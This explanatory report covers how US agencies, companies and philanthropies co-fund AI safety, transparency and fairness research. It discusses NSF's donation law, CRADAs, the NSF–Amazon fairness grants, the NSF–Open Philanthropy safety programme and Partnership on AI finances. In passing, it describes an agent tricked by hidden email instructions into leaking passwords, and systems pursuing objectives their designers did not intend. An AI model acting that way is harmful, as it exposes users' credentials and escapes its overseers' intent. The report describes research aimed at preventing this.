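# Public-private partnerships for federal AI research funding: how agencies, companies and consortia co-fund work on safety, transparency and fairness

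## What co-funding means and how agencies may lawfully do it

A public-private partnership is an agreement under which a government body and private parties both contribute money, staff, equipment or services to a shared purpose. In the United States, federal agencies, technology companies, foundations and membership bodies have used such agreements to fund research on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are safe, explainable and fair. The public partners include the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research through competitive grants, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. How much say a company gets in return for its money depends a good deal on the type of legal arrangement used.

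### The research, and why two parties would pay for it

Safety researchers study how a system could cause harm and how to prevent it. A typical project might test whether an AI agent that reads email will leak passwords when someone hides instructions in a message, and then try out defences. Transparency researchers try to make a system's workings open to inspection. For instance, they might examine which marks on a scan lead a diagnostic model to report a tumour, and whether the model is responding to the tissue or to a hospital's label in the corner of the image. Fairness researchers might measure whether face recognition software misidentifies people with darker skin more often than others, and whether different training data closes the gap.

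Much of this work depends on measures that are still unfinished. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) called for standard metrics for explainability and unintended bias as well as accuracy, and acknowledged that many research questions about how to audit AI systems remained open.

Sound auditing methods would help every developer, including competitors of whoever paid for them. Each company therefore has a reason to pay less than the work is worth to the industry, and government has a reason to step in. A company still gets something for a partial contribution. In *A strong S&E ecosystem depends on partnerships*, an essay by the staff of its AI institutes programme, NSF offered companies help in finding the most promising research, through its expert review system, and contact with students who might later work for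 them. In return, NSF expected expertise, money, infrastructure and data sets. The essay ends with an email address for prospective partners, so it is better evidence of what each side hopes for than of what either has received. Companies also have a motive that the essay doesn't mention, because the public gives more weight to a university's finding that a product is fair than to the manufacturer's own.

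If a company would have paid for the research anyway, public money only reduces the company's costs. Research that would not have happened without the partnership is called additionality, and it is much harder to observe than the funding.

### What counts as co-funding

Co-funding means that public and private partners support the same research programme with money or with goods that have a stated value. Often an agency and a private partner issue one public call for proposals, known as a joint solicitation, as NSF and Amazon did for research on fairness. Several contributors can also support a single grant programme, known as a pooled fund; the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) runs one. In-kind contributions are computing credits, model access, equipment or staff time that a partner gives instead of money.

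Some similar arrangements are not co-funding. When an agency hires a firm to test a chatbot that the agency intends to use, that is procurement. A company's own safety team spends private money on questions the company has chosen, and a foundation that gives a university a grant with no agency involved is doing philanthropy. A professor may hold both an NSF grant and an unrelated gift from a company, but the two sponsors have no agreement or common programme.

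Co-funding with companies is easy to confuse with joint funding by two agencies, partly because agencies call both "partnerships". NSF, for example, listed its work on machine-learning hardware with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, alongside its work with Amazon and Intel. It then announced more than $160 million for about eight new AI research institutes. Amazon and Google partly funded the human-AI collaboration theme, Intel the optimisation theme and Accenture the learning theme, while a research arm of the Department of Agriculture funded the farming theme. The announcement did not break down the $160 million, so readers cannot tell how much came from companies.

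The same essay gives a clearer example involving four testbeds for wireless research. More than 35 companies and associations contributed $50 million in cash and in kind, and NSF contributed another $50 million. The leverage ratio, private contributions divided by public contributions, was therefore 1. This ratio depends on how the partners priced the in-kind contributions, and it does not measure additionality, since some of the companies might have built test networks anyway.

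### The legal channels

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which dates from 1849, requires federal officials to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury unless Congress has provided otherwise. An agency therefore needs specific permission to put private money into its own accounts.

NSF has had statutory authority to accept donations for decades. Under 42 U.S.C. 1870(f), it may receive and use donated funds if the donor gives them "without restriction other than that they be used" for one or more of NSF's general purposes. In 2007 Congress added one exception, for donations to specific prize competitions in basic research. Read literally, the rule lets a company give NSF money for science, but the company may not attach a binding condition that the money go to fairness research or to a particular professor, unless the money is for a prize.

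Other paragraphs are less restrictive. Paragraph (e) lets NSF acquire property by gift or loan and pass it on by grant, and Congress did not repeat the ban on restrictions there. Paragraph (h) lets NSF use unpaid personnel. Paragraph (j) lets NSF reimburse other federal agencies for work that NSF could do itself, which is one basis for two agencies funding together. Paragraph (c) is perhaps the most useful for partnerships. It allows "contracts or other arrangements" with organisations for scientific work, without legal consideration where NSF thinks that appropriate, meaning that neither side has to give the other anything of value. An agreement to run one call for proposals and then pay the winners separately seems to fit comfortably within those words, although the paragraph does not mention co-funding.

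Federal laboratories have a different instrument, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code defines it as an agreement between one or more federal laboratories and one or more non-federal parties for specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. The government may contribute personnel, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property or other resources, "but not funds to non-Federal parties", so it cannot pay a company or university that has signed the agreement. The non-federal parties may contribute money as well as all of those resources. The definition excludes procurement contracts and cooperative agreements (federal awards similar to grants, in which the agency stays involved in the work).

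The rest of the section is mostly about who gets what:

- The laboratory may keep the partner's money and use it to hire staff who do not count against the agency's limits on headcount.
- A partner keeps title to inventions that its own employees make alone. For inventions in which laboratory staff had a hand, the laboratory must offer the partner the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field of use. The government normally keeps a free licence for itself in either case.
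- The laboratory must not disclose the partner's trade secrets, and it may hold back commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years (longer in some cases, nuclear technology being the example Congress gave).

A "laboratory" for these purposes is a facility where federal employees, or contractors running a government-owned site, carry out research. The definition fits NIST, which employs its own scientists, but fits NSF poorly because NSF mainly pays other people to do research.

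An agency that wants to fund a company and have the company contribute too may be able to use an other transaction agreement, if Congress has given it the authority. These agreements are called "other" because they are not procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Most of the standard rules for those therefore do not apply, and the parties negotiate their own terms on payment, cost-sharing and intellectual property. The Defense Department uses them most, and its use may grow. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's August 2026 strategy for national security technology pushes Pentagon buyers towards these agreements and towards contracts that pay by milestone. Because the terms are negotiated case by case, outsiders cannot infer what a company may publish, as they roughly can from the standard terms of an NSF grant.

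The last channel, the partnership intermediary, mainly provides help rather than funding. It is a state or local agency, or a nonprofit backed by a state or local government, that a federal laboratory engages to find and assist small firms and universities that could work with the laboratory. An intermediary can introduce the parties in an AI testing project to each other and help with the paperwork, but the project would still need a CRADA or some other agreement.

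The idea of joint funding dates back to at least 1987, when President Ronald Reagan issued an executive order instructing agencies to consider setting up university research centres funded by the federal government, the private sector and, where appropriate, the states. The U.S. Code reprints the order next to the CRADA section.

### One offer of $10 million

Suppose a company offers $10 million for research on fairness in AI. NSF is willing to match it, and the combined money would pay for twenty university projects at $1 million each. NIST would also welcome the help. The table shows four routes the offer could take.

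| Route | Who holds the $10 million | Who selects the research | Whose rules apply | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split funding | The company, until it pays the universities | NSF, with or without the company, as the two have agreed | NSF's for its half of each award, the company's for the other half | NSF's $10 million |
| Gift funding | NSF | NSF | NSF's | $20 million in NSF awards |
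| CRADA | NIST, for whatever the company pays in | The laboratory's director and the company, by negotiation | The CRADA statute and the signed agreement | An agency record of the agreement; sensitive results may stay closed for years |
| Computing credits | Nobody; the company supplies machine time | Whoever the agreement names | The agency's award terms and the company's terms of service | Perhaps the recipients, and a value that the company has set |

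Under split funding, each partner pays its own part of an award. A winning team receives $500,000 from NSF and $500,000 from the company, under two separate documents. NSF's award database shows only the NSF half, so each project appears as $500,000 and all twenty together as $10 million, half the programme's real size. NSF grantees are generally free to publish, but the company could ask in its own document to see papers in advance or to have rights in software, and the NSF record would not show those terms. The partners can prevent some of this in their original agreement. They can also adopt agency-only selection, which means the private sponsor takes no part in choosing which proposals are funded, but split funding does not guarantee this.

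With gift funding, the company donates the money to the agency, which then grants it under its own rules. This gives NSF the most control and the clearest record of what each university received, although the record need not identify which dollars came from the company. However, the company offered the money for fairness research, and on a literal reading of paragraph (f), NSF cannot accept that as a binding condition. NSF could instead design and announce a fairness programme, then accept an unrestricted gift from a company that knows about its plans. Or the company could offer the $10 million as a prize for basic research on fairness, where Congress does permit an earmark. But a prize pays people only after they have succeeded, so it is of little use to a university group that needs two years of salaries before it has a result.

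A CRADA supports joint work by NIST and company staff on a problem both have agreed to, such as a test for bias in speech recognition, rather than twenty university projects chosen by open competition. NIST contributes people and laboratories. The company gets expert attention and the first option on a licence, and the public gets a test built by an agency with no product to sell. The confidentiality clause needs particular scrutiny in this field. If the joint work showed that the company's own product served one group of customers worse than another, the company would probably argue that the finding was commercially sensitive. Whether it qualified would depend on the facts, but the question hardly arises with an NSF grant.

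Computing credits are the hardest of the four to value. The company will probably count them at list price, though spare machine time costs it less. If some credits expire unused, the actual contribution falls further below the announced $10 million. Their legal basis is also less settled. Credits might count as property under paragraph (e), in which case the company could presumably attach conditions, or the company might give them directly to researchers under an arrangement like that in paragraph (c). Credits also cannot pay a doctoral student, so a fairness project that relies mainly on interviews and surveys would have little use for them.

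### The scale of federal spending, and a change of name

The imaginary $10 million gift is small compared with NSF's whole AI budget. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page puts the agency's AI investments at over $700 million each year, so the gift would equal about 1.4 percent of them. But the $700 million covers everything from mathematical theory to AI for biology and student training, and the page gives no separate figure for safety, transparency or fairness. The gift could be large relative to NSF's spending on those three areas.

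The administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2026 across all agencies in the federal computing research programme, according to the programme's annual report, NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Congress may raise or cut such requests. They can also move in different directions within one agency. NSF requested about $285 million for AI in fiscal 2026 for its computing directorate, which usually funds research on AI methods, down from $342 million in its 2024 plan. It also proposed raising the biology directorate's AI funding from $20 million to $50 million. More recently, the emphasis has been on using AI within science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported the pledge in July 2026, when total federal research funding was due to fall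 the following year.

The title of NSF's page reflects a change in federal terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". In most technical writing superintelligence means something that surpasses the best human minds, but the order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. An agency's "SI research" is therefore the same research as before. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), so older awards keep the old wording. In December Giella still found both terms side by side on agencies' websites. On NSF's page, the link labelled "Find funding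 in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence". The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became CAISI, also changed its name that autumn, to CAISSI.

### What the national plans have asked of partnerships

The federal government sets out its priorities for this spending in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The first edition, from 2016, had seven strategies. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, two were to make AI systems safe and secure and to address their ethical and social implications. The 2019 edition kept the original seven and added an eighth, to expand public-private partnerships "to accelerate" advances in AI.

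The reasons for the eighth strategy were practical ones of speed and relevance. According to Federal Times' *Why agencies should look to industry for AI* (2019), agencies and companies could combine facilities, staff and data sets, and could train future researchers. FedManager's *White House Updates AI Strategy* quoted the plan's argument that partnerships bring industry's real problems to university researchers and so enable "use-inspired research". The plan covered safety and ethics under separate headings, and a partnership could satisfy the eighth strategy without advancing either.

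The 2023 edition narrowed that gap a little. NITRD's summary of the 2023 plan kept the heading about accelerating advances but described the aim as sustaining investment in "responsible AI R&D" and putting the results to practical use. In the plan's chapter on measurement, the White House also wanted agencies to open secure testbeds to academic and industrial researchers, and to work with industry consortia and affected communities on standards.

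In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite that plan. NSF's *Request for Information* (2025), published on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), proposed to focus on areas "that industry is unlikely to address" and invited ideas for "novel mechanisms for research partnerships" with industry or universities. Its list of possible priorities, which was explicitly open-ended, included standards, security and reliability but not fairness. The proposed changes reflected the change of government, and ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), a think tank's reply to the request, observed that the plan had always reflected the priorities of the administration in office.

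The two parts of the request conflict, because a company that joins a partnership is willing to pay for at least some of the work, and an agency will struggle to find partners for research that industry will not fund. Companies will pay a third or a half of the cost of some projects but never the whole, and this may be true of a fairly wide range of research on testing and security. It is harder to say how much they will pay for fairness research, since that probably depends on how much pressure their customers and regulators apply.

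No new edition appears to have followed. In mid-2026 NITRD's AI page still carried the 2023 plan and the 2025 request for comments. In its May 2026 report on the fiscal 2026 budget, NITRD tied federal AI research to America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document from July 2025, and said that research "intentionally complements industry investments". In August Stan wrote that OSTP still owed an AI plan, which may or may not be the new edition.

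## Joint grant programmes at the National Science Foundation

NSF has run joint grant programmes on AI safety, transparency and fairness with the Partnership on AI (a membership body that includes technology companies), with Amazon, and with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. NSF chose the projects in each programme. The partners provided their money in different ways, and the philanthropies saw much more of the proposals than Amazon did.

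### From call to award

The partners in a joint solicitation settle the topic and the terms before any researcher applies. NSF and Amazon started talking more than a year before they announced their first grants, according to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*. The NSF call for the third round of their programme, which closed in August 2021, laid out what would happen next:

1. A university sends NSF one proposal, with a single budget for the whole project.
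2. An NSF programme officer gets opinions on it, usually from three to ten outside experts. They apply NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and benefit to society. They also ask whether the research is ambitious, whether the team will try it out in a real system and how well the team plans to measure its results.
3. The programme officer recommends funding or rejection, and a division director decides. NSF aims to finish this within six months.
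4. NSF tells the winners how the two partners will divide the cost, and asks for revised budgets. It sends Amazon the researchers' names, email addresses and institutions, along with the amounts requested from NSF.
5. NSF's grants office issues a grant for NSF's part. Amazon issues its own contract or gift for the rest.
6. The researchers report to NSF every year. Within 120 days of the grant's end they also file a final report and a summary for the public.

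Amazon learned who the winners were only after NSF had chosen them. Applicants wrote their budgets without knowing how much Amazon would pay, which made it hard to tailor a proposal to the company's share. NSF also barred universities from volunteering their own money, so a rich university could not make its proposal look cheaper than a poor one's.

### Exploratory grants with the Partnership on AI

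The first of these programmes was small and quick. On 15 November 2018, NSF's *EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Society* (2018) invited proposals on AI safety, accountability, bias, explainability, privacy, ethics and economic effects. NSF uses exploratory grants for untested ideas that might fail. For this programme, it gave priority to teams that combined computer scientists with social scientists.

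The partners expected to support up to 15 projects, each with up to $300,000 over two years. The maximum total of $4.5 million matches the joint pool that the Partnership on AI announced. The Partnership did not say how much of the pool was its own money, so the leverage ratio cannot be calculated from the announcement. A grant of $300,000 would pay for perhaps one or two doctoral students and some of a professor's time.

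Researchers had to send NSF a one-page outline by 9 January 2019. Programme officers used the outlines to decide who could submit a full proposal, which was due by the end of February. This gave NSF staff more influence over who could compete than they would have in a programme where anyone eligible can submit a full proposal.

NSF was solely responsible for reviewing proposals, making decisions and issuing awards, all under its standard terms. The Partnership promised not to oversee the researchers' work or spending, and stated that NSF would disregard membership of the Partnership when choosing projects. The chair of the Partnership's board at the time ran Microsoft's research laboratories, so applicants might reasonably have wondered whether membership would help their chances or criticising members would hurt them.

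The arrangement resembles gift funding because NSF issued every award, but the announcement does not describe how the Partnership's money reached the agency. NSF required each project's title to begin with "AI-DCL:", and readers can use that prefix to find the resulting grants in its database.

### Fairness in AI with Amazon

Amazon's programme was several times larger. In Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*, Henry Kautz, who headed the NSF division in charge of the programme, said that each partner intended to provide about $10 million over three years. NSF announced ten projects in March 2020 (Wright, 2020, *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI*), eleven more the next year (NSF, 2021) and a final thirteen in 2022, for a total of 34.

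Awards became smaller and more numerous. The first NSF call, in 2019, offered six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million each. The 2021 call offered ten to twelve awards of $600,000 to $1 million. NSF anticipated $7.6 million in funding for each call, and both times it made more awards than planned.

In its 2021 call, the NSF acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on what fairness means. Computer scientists had mostly worked with statistical measures, which can conflict. For a lender that uses software to score loan applicants, statistical parity means approving the same share of applicants from each group. Calibration means that about 10 percent of the people given a 10 percent risk score default, whichever group they belong to. If two groups default at different rates, a lender with calibrated scores and a single cut-off will usually approve different shares of each. The NSF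 welcomed proofs that particular measures are incompatible and asked for advice from the people who would have to use the systems.

Some of the funded projects were closely related to Amazon's business, such as work at the University of Illinois on speech recognition for people with regional accents or disabilities, and work at Columbia University on discrimination in advertising auctions and pricing. Others dealt with refugee resettlement, juvenile justice and the care of patients at risk of seizures.

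#### What Amazon could see and use

NSF strictly reserved the selection of proposals for itself. Amazon could not take part in the reviews or observe them, and it did not receive the proposals. NSF told it only how many proposals were submitted, how many organisations applied, and how many proposals received each rating.

The rules for people who worked with Amazon were looser. In the 2021 call, Amazon employees and consultants could join a proposal if their main job was elsewhere and they took part only in that role, so a professor who consulted for Amazon one day a week was still eligible. The 2019 call did not restrict who could lead a project. The only significant change from 2020 listed in the 2021 call was a new budget range, so NSF probably added the rule in the 2020 round.

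Amazon gained more from the terms on intellectual property, at least as they stood in 2021:

- Researchers had to release all the code they wrote under a permissive open-source licence, such as BSD or Apache. Anyone can put such code into a commercial product and keep the rest of the product secret. The call excluded the GNU General Public License and similar licences, which can oblige a company distributing a product built on the code to share its own code too. NSF and Amazon could agree exceptions for established open-source projects.
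- Researchers could apply for patents, provided they gave both NSF and Amazon a free, worldwide licence that each could pass on to others. The licence was non-exclusive, so the university could still license the invention to other companies.
- Researchers had to publish all results, data and software promptly. They could hold back data and software describing an invention for long enough to file a patent application.

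Suppose a university team patented a way to find accent bias in a speech recogniser. Amazon could use the invention in its products without paying. A rival might have to buy a licence from the university, unless the rival used the team's code and the code's licence covered the patent, as the Apache licence can. Amazon's legal advantage was therefore limited to patented work. The code and papers were available to everyone, and a ban on copyleft licences suits any company that sells software.

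Amazon could also ask for progress reports, calls and site visits. NSF told researchers not to include anything confidential, and it did not share their NSF reports with Amazon. Company scientists could advise a project if the researchers asked, but the researchers did not have to follow the advice. Project leaders were to meet up to twice a year, once in Washington and once probably in Seattle, Amazon's home city. The company got to know the researchers and their students this way, and Kautz openly described job opportunities as one of the benefits for students.

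#### How much an award was worth

NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the agency's list of awards shows only the part NSF paid, so a reader has to look elsewhere for the full sum.

NSF's award record for a University at Buffalo project on AI fairness in foster care omits the share paid by Amazon. University at Buffalo's *UB receives $800,000 NSF/Amazon grant to improve AI fairness in foster care* (2020) gives the combined total. A copy of the record on Grantome, a website that republishes grant data, lists NSF's part as $468,631, which would make Amazon's $331,369. The total is not quite certain, because the project page, University at Buffalo's *Building a Fair Recommender System for Foster Care Services*, gives $816,000. On either figure, NSF's record leaves out slightly more than two-fifths of the money.

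Two other universities themselves reported how NSF and Amazon split the funding for a project. The Machine Learning for Good Laboratory's *End-to-End Fairness*, a project page at New York University, lists a $625,000 NSF grant and $375,000 in "unrestricted gifts from Amazon". The University of Maryland reported the same two amounts for a project on graduate admissions.

NSF announced up to $9.5 million for the 13 projects in the 2022 round, but the amounts in Amazon Science's announcement of the grants add up to only about $6.26 million. Ten of the 13 amounts are below $600,000, the smallest total budget the call allowed, and the amount for the Maryland project matches NSF's share exactly. Amazon Science therefore seems to have listed NSF's contributions without Amazon's.

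| Award | NSF's part | Amazon's part | Total | Amazon's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, foster care | $468,631 | $331,369 | $800,000 | 41% |
| New York University, public-sector decisions | $625,000 | $375,000 | $1,000,000 | 37.5% |
| Maryland, graduate admissions | $625,000 | $375,000 | $1,000,000 | 37.5% |
| All 13 awards of 2022 | about $6.26 million | up to about $3.24 million | up to $9.5 million | about 34% |

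NSF paid more than half in every row, although the partners had intended to contribute equally. Amazon may have paid a larger share of the earlier awards or counted other costs towards its $10 million, or the partners may have moved away from an even split. The leverage ratio for the 2022 awards was about 0.5, whereas equal contributions would have made it 1.

#### What two of the projects produced

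More than 20,000 young people a year in the United States reach the age limit for foster care without rejoining their families. The Buffalo team set out to build software that would help caseworkers decide which of them to offer services, such as job training, before a crisis. The team worked with Hillside, a nonprofit agency in Rochester, and with a council of young people who had recently left care.

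*A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (Du, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022), which NSF's repository lists under the Buffalo award, raises doubts about predictive software in child welfare. The researchers examined a tool already in use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that estimates risk to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. They used federal records from 2000 to 2017 to model how Black and white children enter and leave foster care in New York, then simulated the effects of adopting the tool in the state. They found that it would not necessarily reduce the number of children in care or make the system more racially equitable. They concluded that machine learning might be more useful for studying policies than for making decisions about individual families.

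The result depends heavily on assumptions. The federal records cover only children who entered care, so the researchers had to assume how many other children the authorities left at home after a report. Still, the programme's call had referred to AI systems that society would readily accept, and the programme funded a paper that argued against one such system.

The same award supported a wider range of work than its title suggests. The NSF repository lists interviews with Hillside staff about how they draw up a child's first treatment plan, and a study of how their work is organised. It also lists a framework for judging forecasts of neighbourhood change, and a proof that schools can gain by misleading the software that helps students rank them. *A computational social science approach to understanding predictors of Chafee service receipt* addresses the award's original subject, services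 for young people leaving care. None of the listed abstracts reports that caseworkers had started using a finished recommender.

The New York University team studied decisions about housing and criminal justice. It divided a decision into seven stages, from the original data to the outcome, and looked for ways to detect where bias enters and how it spreads. One of its papers estimates how unevenly people use 311, the city's telephone line for complaints. If tenants in some areas complain less about equally bad housing, a city that sends inspectors where complaints are highest will neglect those tenants, even if its software handles every complaint the same way.

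The Machine Learning for Good Laboratory lists twelve published papers and three student theses under the project. The list includes work on social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, which has little obvious connection with the proposal. The laboratory also acknowledges a second NSF grant, so it is difficult to tell which papers would have existed without the award.

NSF hoped to learn from the Amazon programme how to design better partnerships. Lists of publications are weak evidence for this, and the scores of rejected proposals, which NSF holds, would be more useful. An evaluator could use them to compare researchers who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly lost, and see how many of those who lost did the work anyway with other money.

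NSF now marks the programme as archived.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF issued a call for proposals on AI safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would regrant the money to researchers. If that was the whole private contribution and NSF spent the full $20 million, the leverage ratio was one third, with $5 million of private money to $15 million of federal money.

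A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a car that uses a trained model to recognise pedestrians. The usual way to test such a model is to measure how often it is right on a fixed set of examples. In the call, the funders considered this inadequate for systems that will meet conditions missing from the test, and they asked for guarantees about the whole system.

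A team working on a delivery robot, for example, would have to define safety in plain English, perhaps as never coming within half a metre of a pedestrian. It would list the conditions under which the robot would meet that standard, such as daylight and dry pavements. It would then need a technique, at least partly automated, for establishing how far the robot met the standard, and a rigorous test of that technique. Because checking every possible situation might be impossible, the call allowed teams to rely on systematically generated data, as long as the data came from realistic and suitably pessimistic conditions.

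The call also barred teams from justifying a project by saying that a more accurate model would be safer as a side effect. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which would rule out work on hidden instructions that trick an email agent into leaking passwords. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four years. The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

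#### The first awards

NSF announced 11 projects from the first deadline, worth $10.9 million in total. It had expected to fund about nine. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to search for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software to prevent the same failures. A Princeton team proposed a supervisor that would monitor a robot's actions and intervene when necessary. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, planned to study how power systems behave in rare events.

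Open Philanthropy classes its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, and parts of the call reflect that interest, mentioning systems that competently pursue objectives their designers did not intend and inviting methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models. But only two of the 11 projects focused on systems that generate content, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois. Most of the others were about robots, vehicles, power systems or methods for training automated control systems.

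The demand for precise guarantees may explain this. An engineer can define a collision mathematically, but a harmful answer from a chatbot is much harder to define. Researchers in automated control also had an advantage because their field already used proofs of this kind. A funder that cared mainly about advanced general-purpose models might have chosen different projects, but Open Philanthropy could not choose which projects were funded.

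The second deadline was in January 2024, with another $10 million planned. The call is now archived and takes no further proposals. Archiving the call does not end existing grants, and a four-year project funded from the second deadline could run into 2028.

#### One grant or two

The safety programme used gift funding, so each university managed one grant under one set of terms, whereas Amazon's split funding involved two of each.

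The two methods can mislead the public in opposite directions. NSF's records for the Amazon programme make the projects look smaller than they were. Its records for the safety awards should show their full value, but NSF announced the $10.9 million as its own investment without saying how much came from its partners, so anyone who took the announcement literally could overestimate what taxpayers had spent.

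Open Philanthropy described its grant as support for this specific programme, although 42 U.S.C. 1870(f), read literally, bars donors from earmarking money this way. NSF may have accepted the gift without a binding condition or relied on its broader power to make arrangements for scientific work.

The philanthropies saw much more than Amazon did. They could observe the review process and read proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and NSF agreed to share information from the projects' annual and final reports. Only NSF could decide on awards. The philanthropies' employees could not take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support, whereas some people with ties to Amazon could join Amazon's programme. The special conditions in the safety call did not give the donors a patent licence.

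There is a reasonable case for treating companies and foundations differently as partners. Proposals contain unpublished ideas that Amazon could use in products it sells, while a foundation has no such products. But a foundation that makes its own AI safety grants may later receive an application from a researcher whom NSF turned down, and it will already know what the reviewers thought. This could help a good proposal find money elsewhere, but it could also mean that one bad review harms a researcher twice. The Amazon rules avoid this problem, though they also prevent the company from learning much about why some proposals failed.

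### The AI Research Institutes

The $160 million call for about eight National AI Research Institutes works out to roughly $20 million each, about 20 times the average safety award. Intel, Capital One and the Simons Foundation, which supports basic science, have joined federal agencies in funding institutes.

When NSF alone selects an institute, it decides less about the research than it does with a single-project grant, because an institute runs many projects under one award. Companies in the $160 million call supported particular themes, so they influenced which subjects got the extra money even if NSF alone picked the winning universities. Once an institute is running, its leaders decide much of what it studies, and a sponsor may have chances to talk to them that it never had with NSF's reviewers.

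TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI, is sponsored by two federal agencies, NSF and NIST. An award funded only by these agencies is joint public funding, even if a private university receives part of the grant. If a company lent staff to the institute under an agreement with NSF or NIST, the arrangement would become a public-private partnership. It would also be co-funding if the partners put a stated value on the staff time. An informal advisory role for the company would not be enough to make it a partnership.

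## What members contribute to the Partnership on AI and the NIST consortium

Members of a consortium contribute staff time and expertise more often than NSF's partners in its joint grant programmes, who mostly contributed money. A consortium can be an organisation or an agreement, and its members may pool money for research, pool work by lending people, data or software to a joint project, or agree on practices, such as what a developer should publish about a new model. The Partnership on AI and the NIST consortium mainly pool work and agree on practices, so a university team that needs two years of salaries would not normally apply to either.

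Some consortia charge for membership. Companies can join the AI Alliance's trade association, where an invited "anchor member" pays $75,000 a year and gets a seat on the programme steering committee, the right to lead a working group and an early look at research, with a chance to comment. The Alliance's charitable arm asks its members for no money, but expects each to give time, talent or assets to at least one working group or project.

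### Who pays for the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016, according to the encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI*. An Apple executive joined the board the following January. Multi-year grants from these companies supported the Partnership at first, according to its page *Transparency and Governance*.

The table gives its finances in millions of dollars, from the tax data in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

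| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership ran a deficit for five years in a row, and its net assets fell by more than half between 2018 and 2023. This was probably less serious than it looks, because American charities normally record a firm multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. The founding grants would therefore have inflated revenue in 2017 and 2018 and then paid for work in later years. Contributions rose by about $2.5 million in 2024, and the Partnership ended that year with a surplus.

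Contributions over the eight years totalled about $57 million, slightly less than the cost of three of NSF's AI institutes. The Partnership spends most of its money on its own staff. Pay and benefits for its 28 employees made up 69 percent of its expenses in 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). It paid no grants in 2023 or 2024, though Partnership on AI's *2020 Return for PARTAI Open to Public Inspection* (2023) lists $222,868 in grants, about 4 percent of that year's programme spending. The 2018 call with NSF was therefore unusual for the Partnership, which mostly employs people to run discussions and write guidance.

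The Partnership's 2024 tax return shows how much it relies on large donors, though it does not list what each one gave. A charity of this type must calculate how much each private donor gave above 2 percent of the charity's total support over five years. For 2020 to 2024, that threshold was about $700,000 per donor, and the amounts above it totaled $15 million, out of $33.3 million in contributions.

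Large donors therefore gave at least 45 percent of the money. The real share is higher, because the calculation leaves out the first $700,000 from each. If there were six such donors, for example, they gave about 58 percent. These donors could be companies or foundations.

Companies provided 53 percent of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropies 47 percent, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Each for-profit partner makes a yearly charitable contribution, but the Partnership does not publish a price list. The report names about 140 partners, roughly 25 of them companies. If contributions in 2025 were close to those of 2024, the average company gave roughly $180,000. Any one company's contribution may differ greatly from that average, since a founding company and a start-up are unlikely to give the same amount.

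The Partnership classifies its main corporate funding as general support, which a company cannot earmark for a programme. It adopted this rule to keep companies from having undue influence over its agenda. The rule prevents a company from funding one study and withholding money from another, but it offers less protection against a large donor that threatens to leave.

### Seats on the board, and the members without them

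The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. When it began, six non-profit directors joined six from the founding companies, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat that rotates between them each year. If every director attends and votes, neither side can pass anything without at least one vote from the other.

The Partnership on AI's directors approve its overall research strategy and decide which organisations may become partners. They do not decide the findings of individual projects, even when a recommendation would hurt a founding company's profits. The 2024 tax return lists 19 voting directors and counts 17 as independent. In a tax return, independence mainly means that a director receives no significant pay from the charity and has no significant business dealings with it, so an Apple or IBM employee can qualify.

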